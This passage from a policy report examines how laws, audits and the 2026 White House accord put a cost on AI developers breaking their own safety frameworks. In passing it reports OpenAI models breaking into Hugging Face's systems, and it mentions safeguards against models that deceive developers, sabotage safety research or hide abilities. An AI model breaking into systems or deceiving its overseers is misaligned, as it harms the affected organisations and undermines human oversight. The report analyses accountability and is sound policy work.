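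Companies could run a small randomized trial with less important promises, though they could not sensibly decide at random whether to pause. Anthropic already publishes some of its safety goals in the hope of pushing staff to meet them. It could draw up 20 goals of similar difficulty, publish ten chosen at random, keep the other ten private, and have an outsider judge which ones it met. If it met eight of the public goals and five of the private ones, that would be encouraging but weak evidence, because chance alone would favor the public goals by at least that much about one time in six. Several companies would have to pool their results before anyone could be confident.

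## Do laws and audits put a real cost on breaking a pledge?

Laws now put some cost on breaking a safety pledge, but it is small compared with the cost of holding back a model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own safety framework, and New York will have a similar power from January 2027. Larger penalties are possible in the European Union, or when a company has misled its customers or investors. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator is known to have fined an AI developer for breaking its framework. Audits are at an even earlier stage. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but they face no penalty if they don't.

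### How a voluntary text gains a penalty

California and New York require companies to write a framework and follow it. The EU instead requires developers to manage the risks of their models, and treats a framework as part of how they show that they do. General laws against deception also apply to a company that describes its framework falsely, even if the framework is voluntary.

| Law | Punishes breaking the framework? | Punishes misdescribing it? | May the company rewrite it? | Maximum penalty in December 2026 |
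|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Yes | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Yes | None yet; then $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| **EU AI Act and its code of practice** | Only if the company also breaks the Act | Yes, if it misleads the regulator | Yes, but the regulator can find the new version inadequate | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
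| **US consumer-protection law** | No | Yes, if the claim would matter to customers | Yes | Varies; $2,500 per violation under California's unfair-competition law |
| **US securities law** | No | Yes, if the claim would matter to investors | Yes | No fixed limit on damages, which depend on investors' losses |

### California's law and New York's copy

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes their approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside testing and the risks of using models internally. The law leaves the framework's content almost entirely to the developer, and only California's Attorney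 General can sue for penalties.

The company may also rewrite its framework at any time. It must publish a justification, but the law sets no standard for a good one. The deadline for publishing is 30 days after the change, so new terms could apparently take effect before the public sees them.

A company can also choose which of its promises the fine covers. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that Anthropic published a separate compliance document for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards for them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on this issue, but no one disputes that there are two documents. SB 53 still partly applies to the fuller policy, because it bans materially misleading statements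 about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

Lawmakers considered much larger fines. They cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the fine could have been up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, those maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

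New York will also require large developers to publish and follow frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could eventually make the duties more specific than California's.

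Federal law could also override either state's law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### Ten minutes of revenue

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, in about ten and a half minutes. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted a 30-day breach as 30 violations, the maximum would be $30 million, or a little over five hours of revenue.

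It is more useful to compare the fine with the cost of keeping the pledge. In an example from the previous section, a delay would cost a developer $100 million and its other reasons for delaying were worth $60 million, which left a gap of $40 million. A $1 million fine would close only a fortieth of that gap, even if the company were certain to pay it.

A lawsuit could deter a company more than the fine itself. In the earlier example, an acknowledged breach would cost a company $50 million in goodwill, but there was only a one-in-four chance that outsiders would agree it had broken its word, so its expected loss was $12.5 million. If the company expects the Attorney General to sue and win, it has to expect to lose nearly the full $50 million. The court's finding then adds about $37.5 million to the stake, and the fine adds $1 million. This might be enough to make a company finish a test or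 publish a report on time, but not to hold back a finished model for two months at a cost of $1 billion.

A study of British companies by Armour and colleagues offers some evidence for this effect. The companies lost far more in reputation than they paid in fines, but only when they had wronged customers or investors. Publicity is therefore likely to work better against a developer that lied about its testing than against one that openly took a risk with other people's safety.

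Developers could also come to treat a small fine as a price, as parents may have at the day-care centres in Haifa. If a developer paid $1 million for releasing a model early, it and its rivals would learn how little the breach cost. A lawsuit is harder to treat as a price because the state has to accuse the company in public, and customers or investors may then bring their own claims. Much may depend on how the first case ends. A long trial and a finding against the company would probably raise the stake for every developer, while a quiet settlement with no admission of fault might lower it.

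### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in its report on the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first release it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at the High level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, and so had broken both its framework and the law. OpenAI disputes the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

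OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Its tests and internal advisers had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect measures. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in benchmarks of independent work, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release.

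OpenAI may always have meant its framework to work this way. But it published this interpretation in the same report that announced the release, so nobody could have relied on it before then. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule, and it is unclear how a judge would treat a framework that the company wrote and is free to amend. The law's good-faith exemption would not settle this question, because it covers misleading statements but not failures to comply.

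The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and there was no public ruling on the allegation by early December. The question came up again in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). That is a fair question about the later models, but their autonomy doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

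Johnston also thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but it still leaves some. Gallagher reports that in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to release a model with a dishonesty rate above 50 percent on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

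### Europe's larger fine

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet that duty. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to adopt a safety framework, follow it and report to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. Breaking the framework does not by itself lead to a fine, but it could be evidence that the company failed to manage risks as the Act requires. A company that leaves the code must still comply with the Act.

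The Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its timetable gave the Commission the power to impose these fines from August 2026. For the company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. That is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission can also judge the framework itself. In California, a company that weakens its framework and then follows the weaker version has complied, whereas the European regulator could still decide that the weaker version doesn't control the risk. The European system comes closest to giving a voluntary pledge both a substantial penalty and an outside judge. But the regulator may hesitate to impose the maximum fine over a judgment on which experts disagree.

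### Penalties for false claims

General deception laws punish a company for misleading people about its pledge, but they do not require it to keep the pledge. A company that meant to keep its pledge and later abandons it has not lied. A company risks liability if it never meant to keep the pledge, says it ran tests that it skipped, or keeps advertising a policy it has dropped.

In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as one about deceptive safety claims and public risk. The lawsuit followed an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, during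 which the state subpoenaed OpenAI in September. A court has yet to decide the allegations.

SB 53's cap does not necessarily limit such a case, because the law leaves the state's other remedies in place. California's unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a company can commit many violations. If a court counted each of 400,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Courts have a lot of freedom in how they count violations, so the actual penalty could be far smaller.

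The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the commission's inquiry covers OpenAI and other developers. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under that ban. It usually obtains an order first and can then seek about $53,000 for each violation of the order. It would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which may be difficult if most of them have never heard of the company's safety framework.

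Investors have more reason to care. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long been publicly traded, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion falsely claims that it followed its safety framework, and its shares fall 2 percent when the truth comes out, costing shareholders $20 billion. If a tenth of that loss fell on people who bought while the claim was inflating the price, they could seek $2 billion. They would have to prove that the false claim, and not other news, caused the fall.

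Companies can reduce this risk by writing carefully. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". American law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts and plans with proper warnings, though not for those made in an initial public offering. Phrases such as "we intend" and "where appropriate" therefore make a pledge legally safer but weaker as a commitment device. Deception law gives developers a strong reason to be truthful about what they have done, but it may also lead them to promise less.

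### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The two-page text has four points, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company will

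- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from breaking into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

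Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball). However, the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

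The accord originally had no dates. The White House announced some after a meeting in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

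A company that misses these dates faces no stated penalty. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House described them as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the controls are strong enough or the model is safe to release.

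The companies will probably meet the December deadline, since hiring an auditor is cheap and many people will ask whether they have done it. The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely announces that an independent auditor has checked its controls may violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements or general laws against deception.

### Judges from outside

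The trials and company records described so far support several changes to how developers make pledges. The best supported is to have someone other than the company judge whether it has kept its pledge, as the bank did with the Philippine smokers and the nuclear industry's institute did with power plants.

A dispute between Google and the Midas Project over safety testing shows how such a judge could help. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Gallagher reports, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 percent on a difficult benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the Midas Project suspected that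 Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. An inspector with access to Google's records could probably have checked this in a day.

AI companies and lawmakers are considering plans for such judges. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before release, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026), would provide for federal oversight and independent evaluation. It went to committee in July.

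However, an outside judge can only apply the rules it is given. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit of its compliance document because the document requires so little. She points to company accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to choose the best standards now. An outside board of engineers might partly address his concern, but its members would have to come from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the AI companies.

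### Money put up in advance

A developer could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if an independent judge found a serious breach. This would copy the smokers' contract, and the company could choose a sum large enough to matter. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the pledge, *m* the value of the company's other reasons for keeping it, and *p* the chance that it would lose the bond after a breach. The bond *D* makes the difference if

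*p* × *D* > *c* − *m*.

If keeping a pledge costs a company $100 million, its other reasons to keep it are worth $60 million, and breaking it carries an even chance of losing the bond, the bond has to exceed $80 million to make keeping the pledge worthwhile. A company that kept its pledge would get the bond back and could earn interest on it in the meantime, so the bond would cost a sincere company little.

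Getting anyone to sign is difficult. Few smokers accepted deposit contracts, and a company would also have to explain to its shareholders why it had put their money at risk. None of the three frameworks compared earlier includes a bond. A government or a large customer could require one, but that would be closer to regulation than to a voluntary pledge. A large bond would also increase the pressure to find that no breach had occurred, so combining it with self-assessment would be unwise.

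### Warning before a rewrite

Developers could promise to announce any weakening of a pledge some months before it takes effect, and to keep the old terms for any model already in testing. Changes that strengthen the pledge could take effect immediately. SB 53 allows developers to announce a change after making it. Advance notice would stop a company from weakening its terms on the day of a test, and would give employees, customers and legislators time to object before the change takes effect.

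Such a rule would slow a company down when it had a good reason to change course, such as finding that a safeguard was useless. It would also only delay the change. A company that expected to cross a threshold in the spring could announce a weaker pledge in the winter, and it would lose nothing unless people objected strongly. People might also disagree about whether a revision weakened the pledge, as they did over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

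### Waiting if rivals wait

A pledge that applies only if competitors make the same one removes the best excuse for breaking it, which is that a careless rival would win. Such pledges worked in Han and colleagues' model, provided that someone could detect and punish cheating. Anthropic has taken a small step toward this. According to Williams and Freund, it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost.

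Such pledges work only if each company knows what the others are doing. If a developer can't tell whether its rival has stopped training, it can claim to believe that the rival hasn't. Verification would help, but competitors who share their training plans and agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), reports that Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit may fail, since public statements in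 favor of a slowdown are not necessarily an agreement. But it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against any joint pledge that limits training or releases. The accord avoids most of this problem because it asks companies to check their own controls, not to limit training or releases. A government could reduce the legal risk further by imposing the limit itself or by giving companies clear guidance on what they may agree to.

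### Targets within reach

Judging by Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's weapons filters, companies do better with demanding but achievable targets than with distant ones. A developer could divide a distant promise, such as protecting its models from hackers who work for a state, into steps that each have a deadline and a named person responsible.

A company that sets its own targets, though, will be tempted to choose ones it would have met anyway. Williams and Freund suggest adding duties that would cost little but be harder to fudge, such as a minimum level of investment in the safety goals and board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability. An outsider could check both from the company's records, but neither duty would specify when the board should refuse a release.
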